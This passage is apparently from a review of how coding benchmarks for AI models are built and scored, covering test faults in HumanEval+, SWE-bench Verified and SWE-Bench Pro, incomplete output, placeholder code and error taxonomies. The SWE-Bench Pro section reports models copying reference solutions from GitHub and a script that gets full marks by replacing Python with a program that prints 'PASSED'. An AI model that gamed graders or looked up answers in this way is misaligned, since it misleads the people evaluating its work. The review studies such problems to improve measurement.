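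The choice of tests matters more than the number. Liu and colleagues made a reduced test set with about 16 tests per problem, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, nearly as low as its score with 764 tests per problem. When they chose just enough tests to run the same branches of the code as the full set, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, close to its original score. The most useful tests were ones that other models' wrong programs had already failed.

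### When the reference solution is wrong

Generating tests this way only works if the reference solution is correct. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs and three were too slow.

The reference solution for problem 124, which checks whether a date is valid, rejected December 31, 1999. It lacked a pair of brackets, so a 30-day limit meant for April, June, September and November applied to every month. The original tests did not expose the mistake, but if Liu and colleagues had generated new tests from this reference, a correct program would have failed on any valid date on the 31st. They rewrote and tested all the reference solutions to prevent this.

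The contracts also keep the tests from enforcing behavior that the docstring doesn't specify. Without them, if the docstring didn't specify what to do with a negative number, the tests would accept only the reference solution's arbitrary answer.

HumanEval and MBPP are now too easy to separate the best models. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, leading models score 95% or higher on both, and faults in the problems account for most of the remaining errors. HumanEval+ is harder, but older models, far behind today's best, already do well on it. Jadhav and colleagues measured 79.3% for GPT-4o and 89.6% for GPT-4.1 with a bare prompt.

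### From short functions to real software projects

Benchmarks for current models often use tasks from real software projects. In SWE-bench and its successors, the model gets a project's code and a description of a problem. It edits the code, and hidden tests grade the edit, called a patch.

These tests come from the project developers' own fix for the problem. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that most of them were written to confirm that one fix works, not to accept every fix that works. False fails are therefore a bigger risk than in HumanEval, whose short functions leave fewer details open.

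Human annotators had screened one version, SWE-bench Verified, to remove unfair tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty.

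OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale AI built this benchmark from pairs of consecutive versions of a project. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, a pair qualified if some tests failed on the older version and passed on the newer one. Engineers then wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task. A patch must pass the new tests without breaking the ones that already passed. The public set has 731 tasks, and the reference patches change an average of 107 lines in about four files.

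Models attempt these tasks in a harness, with up to 250 turns in many of Scale's runs. The scores are therefore not comparable with HumanEval's, which come from single completions.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

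An automated filter first read each task's instructions, models' attempts at it and the tests. It flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken, and these went through two separate reviews:

- **Agents with a human supervisor.** AI agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inspected the project's code and ran the tests. They checked whether a model could have worked out a missing detail from the surrounding code. After several repeats, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
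- **Engineers.** Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own opinion from the prompt, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. This review judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

The engineers and the agents identified the same type of fault in 74% of cases, which is reasonable agreement. However, only the automated filter checked the other 445 tasks, so the totals leave out any fault it missed.

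The filter probably missed more weak tests than strict ones. It relied partly on records of failed attempts, which can reveal a test that rejects a good patch but not one that accepts a bad patch. The engineers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post from the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks in which the most common problem was tests that were too lenient.

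### Four faults and their effects

OpenAI sorted the broken tasks into four main types. Three of them usually lower scores, and one raises them.

**Overly strict tests** require a particular implementation that the prompt doesn't specify, so they reject patches that work and lower scores. Aggarwal and Hu give an example from SWE-bench Verified, in which a date selector on a web form crashes if someone submits an enormous year. The task is to stop the crash, but the test also requires the code to return the string "0-0-0". A patch that returned the submitted values, as the selector already did for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

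**Underspecified prompts** also lower scores, because they leave out a requirement that the tests enforce and that a model can't reasonably infer. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe a task to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name can't be read, the prompt says to use the name of its folder, such as "Sample.app", but the test expects "Sample". No system they tried had solved the task, but all five did after they added a sentence about removing ".app". The BigCodeBench instructions that don't name the columns of a CSV file have the same fault.

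This fault is hard to separate from the previous one. In both, the tests require something that the prompt doesn't mention, and changing either the tests or the prompt can fix the mismatch. OpenAI seems to distinguish them by whether the missing detail is about how the code is written or what the program should do.

**Misleading prompts** point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. They also lower scores, most of all for models that follow instructions carefully. The LessWrong post gives an example in which the tests are at fault. In flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the developers had mistakenly made the "is not one of" operator do the same as "is one of". They later fixed it, but the benchmark uses the tests from before the fix. Because 3 is not in the list [5, 3.14159, 4], the operator should return "true", but the test requires "false".

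**Low-coverage tests** check too little, so an incomplete patch can pass. This raises scores. One task in the same post asks for a way to register on a forum with an invitation and no email address. Both of its tests supply an email address, so a patch that still required one could pass. (Tests also say little about whether code is readable or fits the rest of the project, and maintainers reject some code that passes for such reasons.)

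### Broken tasks that models pass

The best model passed 587 of the 731 tasks (80.3%), which it could not have done if 30% of them were impossible. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones.

Weak tests explain some of these passes, but probably not all, since the engineers named them as the main fault in only about 69 tasks. A model can also guess the missing detail, or it may know the original patch. One reader of the LessWrong post, who had audited the whole set, complained that strict tests measure whether a model can guess what the maintainers had in mind or has memorised their code. Strict tests can therefore lower most models' scores while favouring a model that saw the original patch in training.

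Some models looked up the answers. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the site, the model solved only 237 of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A separate team that repaired the benchmark found that blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes.

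The original grader also ran in the same environment that the agent had just used, so an agent could tamper with the grader's tools. Dan and colleagues demonstrated this with a script that got full marks by replacing Python with a program that prints "PASSED", without changing any of the project's code.

Counting only strict tests, or only weak ones, therefore gives a poor estimate of a score's error. The company Datacurve checked individual grades instead and found that SWE-Bench Pro's graders misgraded roughly a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. Datacurve has a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, so it had an interest in the result.

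### How many points strict tests cost

To measure the effect of strict tests, Aggarwal and Hu first had to find them. They showed each task's prompt and tests to two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task if both models answered no. They checked this method on 206 tasks not used to develop it, with labels from earlier human reviews and agents' results. It flagged 89% of the tasks with strict tests and 4% of the sound ones.

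The method flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. On Verified, the 30 best public submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

That gap doesn't prove that the tests are unfair, because the flagged tasks might be harder. So Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the tests' strict requirements and then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% now passed. Counting these as successes would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each submission, or about 7 to 12 points.

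Looser tests can also let bad patches through. As a check, the researchers had Claude loosen the tests on tasks that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. Some of the 61% are probably wrong as well, so strict tests probably lower scores by less than the estimated 7 to 12 points.

Weak tests, by contrast, inflate scores on the same benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu cite earlier work that added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions, and every submission changed rank.

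Nobody has corrected both errors together, but a rough calculation illustrates how they might combine. An average submission in the top 30 solves about 373 of the 500 tasks. Stronger tests would remove about 75 of these, and looser ones would add 33 to 60, so the score would fall by 3 to 8 percentage points. That is a fairly small change, given that more than 100 tasks would get a different grade.

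### The reply from the benchmark's makers

Scale AI and another company, Reflection AI, released a repaired version in October 2026. In their paper on it, Dan and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate without disputing it. They repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, which together make up 66% of the benchmark and leave 642 tasks. They counted each task once, under its main fault:

| Fault | Repaired | Removed | Effect on scores |
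|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 | Lowers |
| Prompt contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Lowers |
| Grading software or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 | Lowers |
| Tests miss part of the task | 1 | 33 | Raises |
| Prompt gives away part of the solution | 18 | 4 | Raises |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

The largest group, faulty grading software, is not among OpenAI's four types. In some tasks, the grader ran the whole project's tests instead of only the relevant ones, so a good patch could fail because the computer ran out of memory or time. For 223 tasks, the repair changed only the grading files. The other 257 repaired tasks make up 35% of the benchmark. This is close to the engineers' 34.1% in OpenAI's audit, though the two groups may not contain the same tasks.

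Dan and colleagues rewrote prompts to match the tests rather than changing tests to match prompts, because a weaker test would change what the benchmark measures. When the tests were at fault, they usually removed the task. To check a rewritten prompt, they gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, and kept the new wording only if the engineer's program passed the hidden tests. This is a good check that the prompt contains enough information. But stating every detail the tests enforce also makes the task easier, so scores on the original and rewritten versions are not comparable.

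The new version blocks the internet while the agent works and grades each patch in a fresh copy of the project. Claude Opus 5, in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, solved 99.4% of the tasks, and the lowest-scoring of the 11 systems tested, which used Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%. Scores were more spread out on a subset of 51 hard tasks, ranging from 52.9% to 98.0%.

Some of those passes may still be false. The repair team judged the tests to be weak in only 34 tasks, half as many as the engineers in OpenAI's audit, and added a new check to just one. Dan and colleagues also acknowledge that the original patches are older than the models, so a model could have memorised them.

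### Writing the tasks from scratch

OpenAI blames many of the faults on the source of the tasks. Developers write bug reports and tests for colleagues who can ask questions, so the tests don't always match the reports. OpenAI hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

DeepSWE, Datacurve's benchmark of 113 tasks, has prompts written from scratch. *TestJack* (2026), a study of faults in coding benchmarks, still found 29 of the tasks (25.7%) to have underspecified prompts. The study counted a requirement as ambiguous if the prompt didn't state it and most of the models that passed the task had ignored it.

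An ambiguous prompt doesn't always lead to a wrong grade. In one of the 29 tasks, which involves a scrolling text window, the prompt allows two readings of how the window should start. The official tests check the starting state only with automatic scrolling on, and both readings give the same result then.

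## Counting incomplete output

A program that stops halfway through fails hidden tests, just as one with a wrong formula does, so researchers need separate checks to tell them apart. The reported score also depends on whether researchers count incomplete responses as failures, leave them out or give them partial credit.

### Four causes and a check for each

A program can be incomplete for at least four reasons:

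| Cause | What the response looks like | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The output limit cut it off | The code stops mid-statement, or there is no code at all | The service reports that it stopped at the token limit, or the code ends with an unclosed bracket |
| The model wrote a placeholder | A function contains only a comment, an empty statement or a fixed answer | Search for such comments, or measure how much code each function contains |
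| The model left out setup code | The function is complete but uses a library that it never imports | The program runs once the grader adds the missing lines |
| The grader failed to extract the code | The full response contains a working program | Apply other extraction rules to the saved responses and compare |

The Snake study skipped these checks, which is how GLM-4's truncated programs ended up among the programming errors.

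It helps to test possible causes of invalid code one at a time, as *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) does for a model whose code had valid syntax only 33.10% of the time. The grader read only the last code block in each response, so it could have missed valid code, but accepting a response if any of its blocks was valid raised the figure to only 33.12%. Truncation wasn't the cause either. Of the 36,051 invalid samples, 35,562 had an extra closing bracket and only one had the unclosed bracket that a cut-off program leaves, so the model itself was writing broken code.

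### When reasoning uses up the output limit

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and both usually count towards the same token limit. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, measured how often the working uses up the limit. They gave seven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a generous limit of 32,000 tokens and one attempt per task. They counted a response as an overflow if it reached the limit without producing the marker that ends the working.

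Overflow was rare on short functions, though one model, OpenReason-7B, overflowed on 27.7% of them. Overflow was much more common on contest problems. For several pairings of model and benchmark, more than half the responses overflowed.

In 94% of the overflows, the model had got stuck repeating itself. The researchers counted a loop only if the repeated text ran for at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles, so they may have missed some. A higher limit would probably just give these models more room to repeat themselves. Ending the reasoning at a fixed point and making the model answer worked better, and raised one model's average pass@1 by almost 20 points. (That is the gain at the best cut-off point, which the researchers picked after seeing the results.)

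Newer models still reach their token limits. In *GVS5H*, Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B five times on each of 100 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Of the 500 responses, 150 reached the limit of 128,000 tokens, but only 35 of those contained no code. Most of the others had found a solution and then kept rechecking it. Responses that reach the limit and responses without code therefore need separate counts. Raising the limit to 250,000 tokens reduced the number of responses without code to 21 and increased the score from 66.8% to 70.0%.

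Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the Doubao-1.6 model with and without its reasoning mode in *IndustryCode*, a benchmark of 579 subproblems from industrial software. Program truncation rose from 1.2% without reasoning to 1.9% with it. They suggest that reasoning uses up the token budget, and that training that penalizes long answers then pushes the model to finish early, leaving comments in place of logic and brackets unclosed.

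The first half of this explanation fits the overflow results, but the second half is conjecture. The increase is also small. Rerunning the truncated tasks with a higher limit would be a simple test. What Zeng and colleagues call context confusion rose much more, from 1.9% to 29.2%. In one case, the model copied a line of background explanation into a C++ file as if it were code, so the file was complete but wouldn't compile.

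### Aider's benchmark of 89 refactoring tasks

In late 2023, many programmers complained that GPT-4 Turbo was "lazy" because it left out code and wrote comments such as "…add logic here…" in its place. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, from the makers of the open-source coding assistant Aider, describes a benchmark they built to provoke and measure this behavior.

A script searched nine popular Python projects for long methods inside even longer classes. A class is a bundle of data and of functions called methods. The script kept the 89 methods that did not use the rest of the object. Each task is to move one of them out of its class and make it a stand-alone function. This is nearly a cut and paste, and the model already has the code in its prompt, so missing code in the result is more likely to mean that the model left it out than that the problem was too hard.

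The grader detects missing code with a syntax tree, a breakdown of a program into elements such as variables, operations and function calls. Each element is a node, and comments have no nodes. If a method had 200 nodes and the new function has 10, the model has left most of it out. To pass, a response must meet four conditions:

- The edited file is valid Python.
- The method now exists as a stand-alone function.
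- The function has about as many nodes as the original method.
- The class is still there and has shrunk by about the same number of nodes.

This method catches missing code no matter how the model words its comment. But the grader never runs the program, so a function with one wrong variable name could pass. Aider calls the method a basic sanity check.

The benchmark's main purpose was to compare two formats for describing a model's edits. Aider's old format used blocks of text to find and replace. The new one was the unified diff, a standard way of showing changes that marks each deleted line with a minus sign and each added line with a plus sign. GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% with the old format and 61% with the new one. The number of tasks with lazy comments fell from 12 to 4, which is the source of the "3X" in the title.

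The score rose by about 36 tasks, though, while only eight fewer tasks had lazy comments. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from elsewhere, such as edits that Aider could now apply correctly or omissions that its comment count had missed. The counts of 12 and 4 are also small. McNemar's test gives p = 0.008 if the four tasks were all among the original 12, and p = 0.08 if none of them were.

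The score also counts failures on files too large for the model to read. These made up 28% of the files for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so it could not have scored above 72%. Its score rose from 26% to 59% with unified diffs, and the 59% would be about 82% if those files were excluded.

Aider also tried some popular prompting tricks, such as telling the model that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000. These lowered the scores with both formats.

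All 89 tasks are edits to existing code, so these percentages are not success rates for writing a program from a prompt. A model that copies a long method faithfully might still leave parts blank when it has to write a new one.

### The model that was meant to be less lazy

In January 2024, OpenAI released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo intended to complete tasks more thoroughly. According to Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*, the new model did worse than the November one with unified diffs. It did better than the November model with the old format, but not as well as either model did with diffs.

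*Refactoring leaderboard* (Gauthier, 2025) lists scores of 50.6% (45 tasks) for the November model and 33.7% (30 tasks) for the January one. The January model used the edit format correctly more often (47.2% against 39.3%), so its lower score probably wasn't a formatting problem. That fits Aider's description of the January model as lazier, although the leaderboard doesn't count lazy comments.

The November model had scored 61% in Aider's original test, ten points higher than on the leaderboard. Ordinary variation between runs, or changes to Aider or OpenAI's service, could explain the difference. Whatever the cause, a gap of a few points between two models on this benchmark means little. When another GPT-4 Turbo came out in April 2024 and scored 34%, Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* called it the laziest version by a significant margin. On the leaderboard,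 it is level with the January model.

These scores are now out of date, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 92.1% in October 2024. Aider also began to log each cause separately on its main benchmark of 225 exercises. A 2025 run of o4-mini on that benchmark had 24 malformed responses, one exhausted context window and no lazy comments.

### Placeholders that the prompt invites

Models can also write placeholders because the prompt looks like an exercise. A Python function with a description and no body could be the start of a finished program or homework for a student to fill in. *Solution or Skeleton?* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested what leads 24 open-weight models to continue a file as one or the other.

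Adding one function above the task usually determined whether a model began its answer with a placeholder. When that function contained only "Your code here", 20 of the 24 models began at least 96% of their answers with some kind of placeholder. When the function was complete, all but one did so less than 8% of the time. The models mostly copied the exact form of the placeholder they had seen. The median placeholder rate was 61.8% when a comment at the top of the file suggested an exercise and 18.2% when it suggested a set of solutions.

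Benchmark prompts can contain such cues. LiveCodeBench's prompt includes the words "YOUR CODE HERE", and Zhang and colleagues found that small models copy them. The effect disappeared when the models answered freely in a chat format, so it mainly affects tests in which a model continues a piece of code.

A model that writes a placeholder can sometimes solve the problem. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small model, began 57 of its 164 HumanEval answers with a placeholder. When the researchers blocked it from writing comments, it solved about 12 more of those 57 problems but still failed most of them.

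Searching for words such as "TODO" is the easiest but an unreliable way to find placeholders. When *Athena* (2025), a system that generates phone apps, instructed its model not to write "TODO" comments, the model began inserting other placeholder comments instead.

### Stubs in small models' code

A stub can also contain real code that does nothing useful. In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters write C++ from 166 sections of public requirements documents. For each section, each model planned up to five functions, then wrote them one at a time.

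A program removed the comments from each function, then sorted the functions by their contents. It counted a function as a stub if the function had no statements, only printed something or returned a fixed value, or contained wording such as "in a real implementation". With an ordinary prompt, 27.8% of the functions were stubs, and most of these were empty. With a prompt that also asked for secure code, 28.5% were stubs.

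One function was supposed to check whether a website's HTML was valid and harmless. The model explained how to parse the page and scan it for dangerous content, named two libraries for the job, and then wrote a function that contained only comments and "return true". It compiles, and it would pass any test that used only valid pages.

Two people checked 100 of the functions by hand, 20 from each of the program's five classes. The program had labelled 60 of them as stubs, and one annotator agreed with about 39 of these labels and the other with about 49. Among the 40 functions that the program had accepted, one annotator found about four stubs and the other about eight. Wrong stub labels raise the estimate and missed stubs lower it, so the true figure could be somewhat above or below 27.8%.

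The models are tiny by current standards, and requirements documents leave out much of what a programmer needs, such as how the data is organised, so the result is a poor guide to what larger models do. It does show that a program can compile and still be incomplete.

### Restoring missing imports

Some responses lack only the lines at the top of the file. BigCodeBench allows for this by ranking models on a calibrated pass@1. According to EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, the grader adds the task's opening code to the start of the model's answer before running the tests. In one task, this code imports the libraries `random` and `statistics`, sets an age range of 22 to 60, and gives the function's name and input.

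A model that returns only the function would normally fail this task, because the program would crash when it used `random`. It can pass if the opening code is restored. Repeating those lines is usually harmless if the model already included them.

Calibration raises a model's score only by the share of answers that are correct apart from the missing lines. It doesn't fix a wrong formula or a program that was cut off. Suppose a model passes 500 of the 1,140 tasks without calibration and another 30 answers lack only an import. Calibration would raise its score from 43.9% to 46.5%, while a model that always writes complete files would gain nothing.

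Like the split code in the Snake study, the missing imports would stop a beginner but are easy for a programmer to fix. Inspect Evals' *BigCodeBench*, another implementation of the benchmark, instead prompts the model to include the imports, so a model that leaves them out has failed to follow instructions.

### Code that the grader loses

Sometimes the grader makes a program incomplete by cutting off part of the model's answer. In fill-in-the-middle tasks, a model gets the code before and after a gap and writes the missing part. One benchmark cuts the answer to a single line if the original code in the gap was one line long. *From Output to Evaluation* (Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg, 2025) shows a correct five-line answer for such a gap, which would fail under this rule.

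The rule affects models differently. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct scored 47.1% on the single-line tasks without the cut and 53.3% with it, because the cut removed extra text that the model tended to add. After Ahmad and colleagues trained the model for this kind of task, it scored 91.6% without the cut and 88.7% with it.

Saving the full responses makes errors like this easy to check. *LibEvoBench* (2026) also reports the extraction failure rate for each model. Some of Claude Sonnet's failures occurred because reasoning text appeared in the answer and broke the expected format.

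### Three ways to score the same response

Once researchers have identified the incomplete responses, they can count them as failures, exclude them from the total, or give them partial credit. An invented example shows how much this matters. Two models each make 20 attempts at a program with ten required features:

- Model A writes 12 perfect programs and 5 that have eight working features. The output limit cuts off the other 3 after the code for six features.
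- Model B writes 13 perfect programs and 7 that have five working features. It never hits the limit.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete responses fail | 12/20 = 60% | 13/20 = 65% |
| Exclude incomplete responses | 12/17 = 71% | 13/20 = 65% |
| Partial credit, judged by reading the code | 178/200 = 89% | 165/200 = 82.5% |
| Partial credit, judged by running the code | 160/200 = 80% | 165/200 = 82.5% |

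The ranking changes with the rule for counting incomplete output. Partial credit gives a truncated file two possible scores, because the file usually won't run and its finished features count only if someone reads the code.

Gao and colleagues' results show a similar reversal. They scored the same responses with empty answers counted as failures, and again with those answers left out:

| Model | Responses without code, of 500 | Counted as failures | Excluded |
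|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 | 90.4% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 88.4% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 20 | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 | 66.8% | 71.8% |

GPT-5.6 Luna is ahead of Qwen3.8-27B by the first rule and behind it by the second. (Both gaps are small enough to be chance.)

Excluding incomplete output gives an accurate success rate only if the missing answers would have succeeded as often as the others. This is unlikely, since models tend to reason longest about the hardest problems. Gao and colleagues tested a system that splits each problem over many separate calls to the same model. It solved 28 of the 35 cases (80%) in which Qwen3.8-27B alone had produced no code and 93% of the rest, so the excluded problems were probably harder than average.

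Excluding incomplete output can also leave models scored on different sets of tasks. *LatentMD* (2026), a study of formatting errors in generated text, drops every truncated response, which removed 12% to 13% of the responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash and none from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

Counting incomplete responses as failures is the better default for one-shot success rates, because a user with the same settings would have received no working program. The main exception is when the test setup is at fault, for example when researchers set the limit on response length too low. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends raising the limit on a separate set of tasks until almost no responses reach it and the score levels off. It also recommends publishing the limit, the typical response lengths, the share of responses that reached the limit, and the conditions that end a response.

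Researchers who exclude responses should check whether doing so changes their results. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026), 27 of 1,500 calls to one model came back empty after the model got stuck in a loop. The researchers reran them at a higher temperature, and 25 finished. They excluded the other two, explained why, and repeated the whole analysis without any of the 27. No comparison changed direction or lost significance. Rerunning gives the model an extra attempt, so a strict one-shot score would count all 27 as failures.

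### Partial credit for whole projects

All-or-nothing scoring becomes harsher as programs get larger. In *Failure-Aware Enhancements for Large Language Model (LLM) Code Generation*, Shen, Peng and Owen (2026) had GPT-5 rebuild 25 projects from GitHub, such as a bookshop and a train-ticket system. Each project had a numbered list of 3 to 31 tasks, averaging 13.

With direct prompting, the model received the requirements and an instruction to write the complete code. With stepwise prompting, it first analysed the requirements, then designed the program, specified tests and wrote the code. The researchers used a checklist for each project to judge which tasks were complete.

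| | Direct prompting | Stepwise prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tasks completed | 80.5% | 96.9% |
| Projects with every task completed | 4 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Average number of prompts | 1.8 | 20.4 |

Direct prompting does fairly well by partial credit, but it failed 21 of the 25 projects under the all-or-nothing rule. A rough calculation shows why the gap is so much wider under that rule. If each task in a 13-task project had an independent 80.5% chance of being complete, the whole project would be complete about 6% of the time (0.805¹³). At 96.9% per task, it would be complete about 66% of the time.

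Direct prompting sometimes took more than one prompt because the program was too long for a single response. Stepwise prompting gave the model a plan to follow, but it also used about 11 times as many prompts, which let the model write far more. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two advantages. A fairer comparison would let direct prompting continue until the model had used as many tokens as it did with stepwise prompting.

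Shen and colleagues judged the code by reading it, because many of the projects needed databases, cloud services or access keys to run. A task that looked complete might still have failed in use, so 80.5% and 96.9% measure how much of each project the model wrote, and the share that worked was probably lower.

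## Sorting failed programs into error types

After a program fails its tests, researchers still have to work out what was wrong with it. The Snake study used three error types that a beginner could spot, and the study of tasks that every model failed used four patterns. Other teams have built longer lists. Nogueira and colleagues, for example, sorted their 86,726 faulty programs into about 30 categories. Percentages from different papers usually aren't comparable, because each team has its own rules for what to label and how to count.

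### Hand-built taxonomies from 2024

Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, sorted 333 faulty Python functions into ten patterns. Three early models had written the functions for CoderEval tasks, which come from real software projects. The most common pattern was misinterpretation, where the code does something other than what the prompt specified. For example, one function was supposed to write a number in a given alphabet but instead used the number to look up a single letter. Another pattern, "incomplete generation", covers missing code, empty functions and functions that stop halfway, so it groups cut-off output with placeholders.

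About 31% of the 333 buggy programs had a misinterpretation fault, although the paper gives the figure as 20.77%. The paper's percentages for the ten patterns must be shares of the labels, not of the programs, because they add up to 100% even though 126 programs had more than one label. They fit a total of 491 labels, of which 102 were for misinterpretation. The same calculation puts incomplete generation at 14% of the programs instead of 9.57%.

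To check the patterns, Tambon and colleagues surveyed 34 people who use or study code-writing models. The respondents had met all ten. They found missing corner cases the hardest to diagnose, because the code looks right, and misinterpretations the hardest to fix. The researchers also argue that the patterns respondents met most often resemble those most common in Codex's failures, but the rank correlation over the ten patterns was only 0.47, which could easily be chance (p = 0.17).

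The other large taxonomies of that year classified failures differently. Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, gave 5,072 failures one label each. The three main types are syntax bugs, which stop Python from reading the program; runtime bugs, which crash it; and functional bugs, which produce a wrong answer. These are divided into twelve narrower types. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, labelled every error in 557 wrong solutions to HumanEval problems with both its cause and its location in the code.

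*Uncovering Weaknesses in Neural Code Generation* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also has categories for faults in the benchmark, such as vague prompts. One dataset it uses, CoNaLa, has how-to questions with short Python answers and no tests, so the study treated any model answer that didn't exactly match the reference as a problem case. Of these cases, 33.70% turned out to be correct. Without a category for grading mistakes, the study would have had to count them as model errors.

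### One program, two labels

Dou and colleagues give the example of a function that rotates a list to the right by n places. Rotating a list of four items by five places has the same effect as rotating it by one, so the program divides n by the length of the list and keeps the remainder. This works unless the list is empty, in which case the program divides by zero and crashes.

Dou and colleagues label this an "incorrect boundary condition check". In the taxonomy that Nogueira and colleagues used for their 86,726 programs, the same mistake in Java would be "divided by zero". Both labels are accurate, since the first refers to the check that the model omitted and the second to the operation that failed.

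One set of labels can't be converted into the other, either. Nogueira and colleagues show a Java program that reads the item two places back in a list without checking that it exists, so it tries to read item −1 and crashes. They label this "out of bounds". Under Dou and colleagues' definition, it would be an incorrect boundary condition check, the same category as the earlier program, whereas Nogueira and colleagues' taxonomy separates the two. Readers therefore can't tell from the published totals alone how many of each there were.

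Even a single team can give a program two labels. One HumanEval task asks for the sum of the squares of the odd numbers in a list, ignoring negative numbers and decimals. CodeGen's program failed to exclude the decimals, and Wang and colleagues recorded the cause as a "missing condition" and the location as an "if error".

### Symptoms and causes

An error type can describe a symptom, such as "divided by zero", or a cause. A script can often read the symptom from the error message. Identifying the cause takes more judgement but is more useful for preventing the error. *Insights from Benchmarking Frontier Language Models on Web App Code Generation* (Cui, 2024) lists both for each of seven error types. For example, a "TypeError" can have many causes, but in this benchmark it meant that the model had used an outdated function from React, a popular toolkit for building web pages.

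With the cause known, Cui could try to prevent the error. Telling Llama 3.1 70B which function to avoid and what to use instead removed all of these errors. Asking for the latest version of React and its navigation library removed 86%, and asking for the latest version of every package removed none. (These figures are for one type of error, so they don't show how much the success rate rose.)

Researchers can also trace some failures to the person who wrote the prompt. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), which draws on project histories, conversations with AI tools and interviews with developers, found a clear reason for 186 faults. The model caused 116 of them and the prompt caused 70, mostly by leaving out a requirement. The model's most common problem was losing track in a long conversation, which can't happen with a single prompt.

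When a program has several faults, a team that allows only one label per program needs a rule for choosing it. Dou and colleagues label the first mistake in the code because an early mistake can lead to later ones. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) uses a similar rule for coding agents, labeling the earliest step that mainly caused the failure.

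If each program gets only one label, the shares of the error types add up to 100% of programs, which avoids the confusion in the figures of Tambon and colleagues. But the count then omits later, independent faults. That study would have lost 158 of its 491 labels this way.

### How Nogueira and colleagues labelled 86,726 programs

The programs come from the PROBE benchmark, which has 1,651 contest-style problems in four difficulty levels. For each problem, seven models each wrote five solutions in each of four languages (C++, Java, C and Rust) with a plain prompt, and five more in each language with a chain-of-thought prompt, for a total of 462,280 first attempts. Among the programs that failed, 52,669 did not compile, and another 34,057 compiled but crashed during at least one test.

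The researchers adapted two lists of categories, one for each kind of failure, from another team's work on 728 programs for LeetCode problems. Besides the changes to "syntax error" and "missing import", they made several others:

- They merged "invalid operators" with "incompatible parameter types", since both mean that the program combines types of data that don't go together.
- They dropped "missing delimiters", such as a missing bracket, as too fine-grained.
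- They dropped the labels that only made sense on LeetCode, and added "missing public class" because a stand-alone Java file needs one.
- They added two categories for Rust's strict rules about how a program uses memory and data types.
- They replaced "heap buffer overflow" with "out of memory", and widened "out of bounds" to cover every attempt to read or write outside a list.

These choices suit most of the errors but leave no obvious category for truncated code. Its unclosed bracket would previously have counted as a syntax error or a missing delimiter, but neither category remains.

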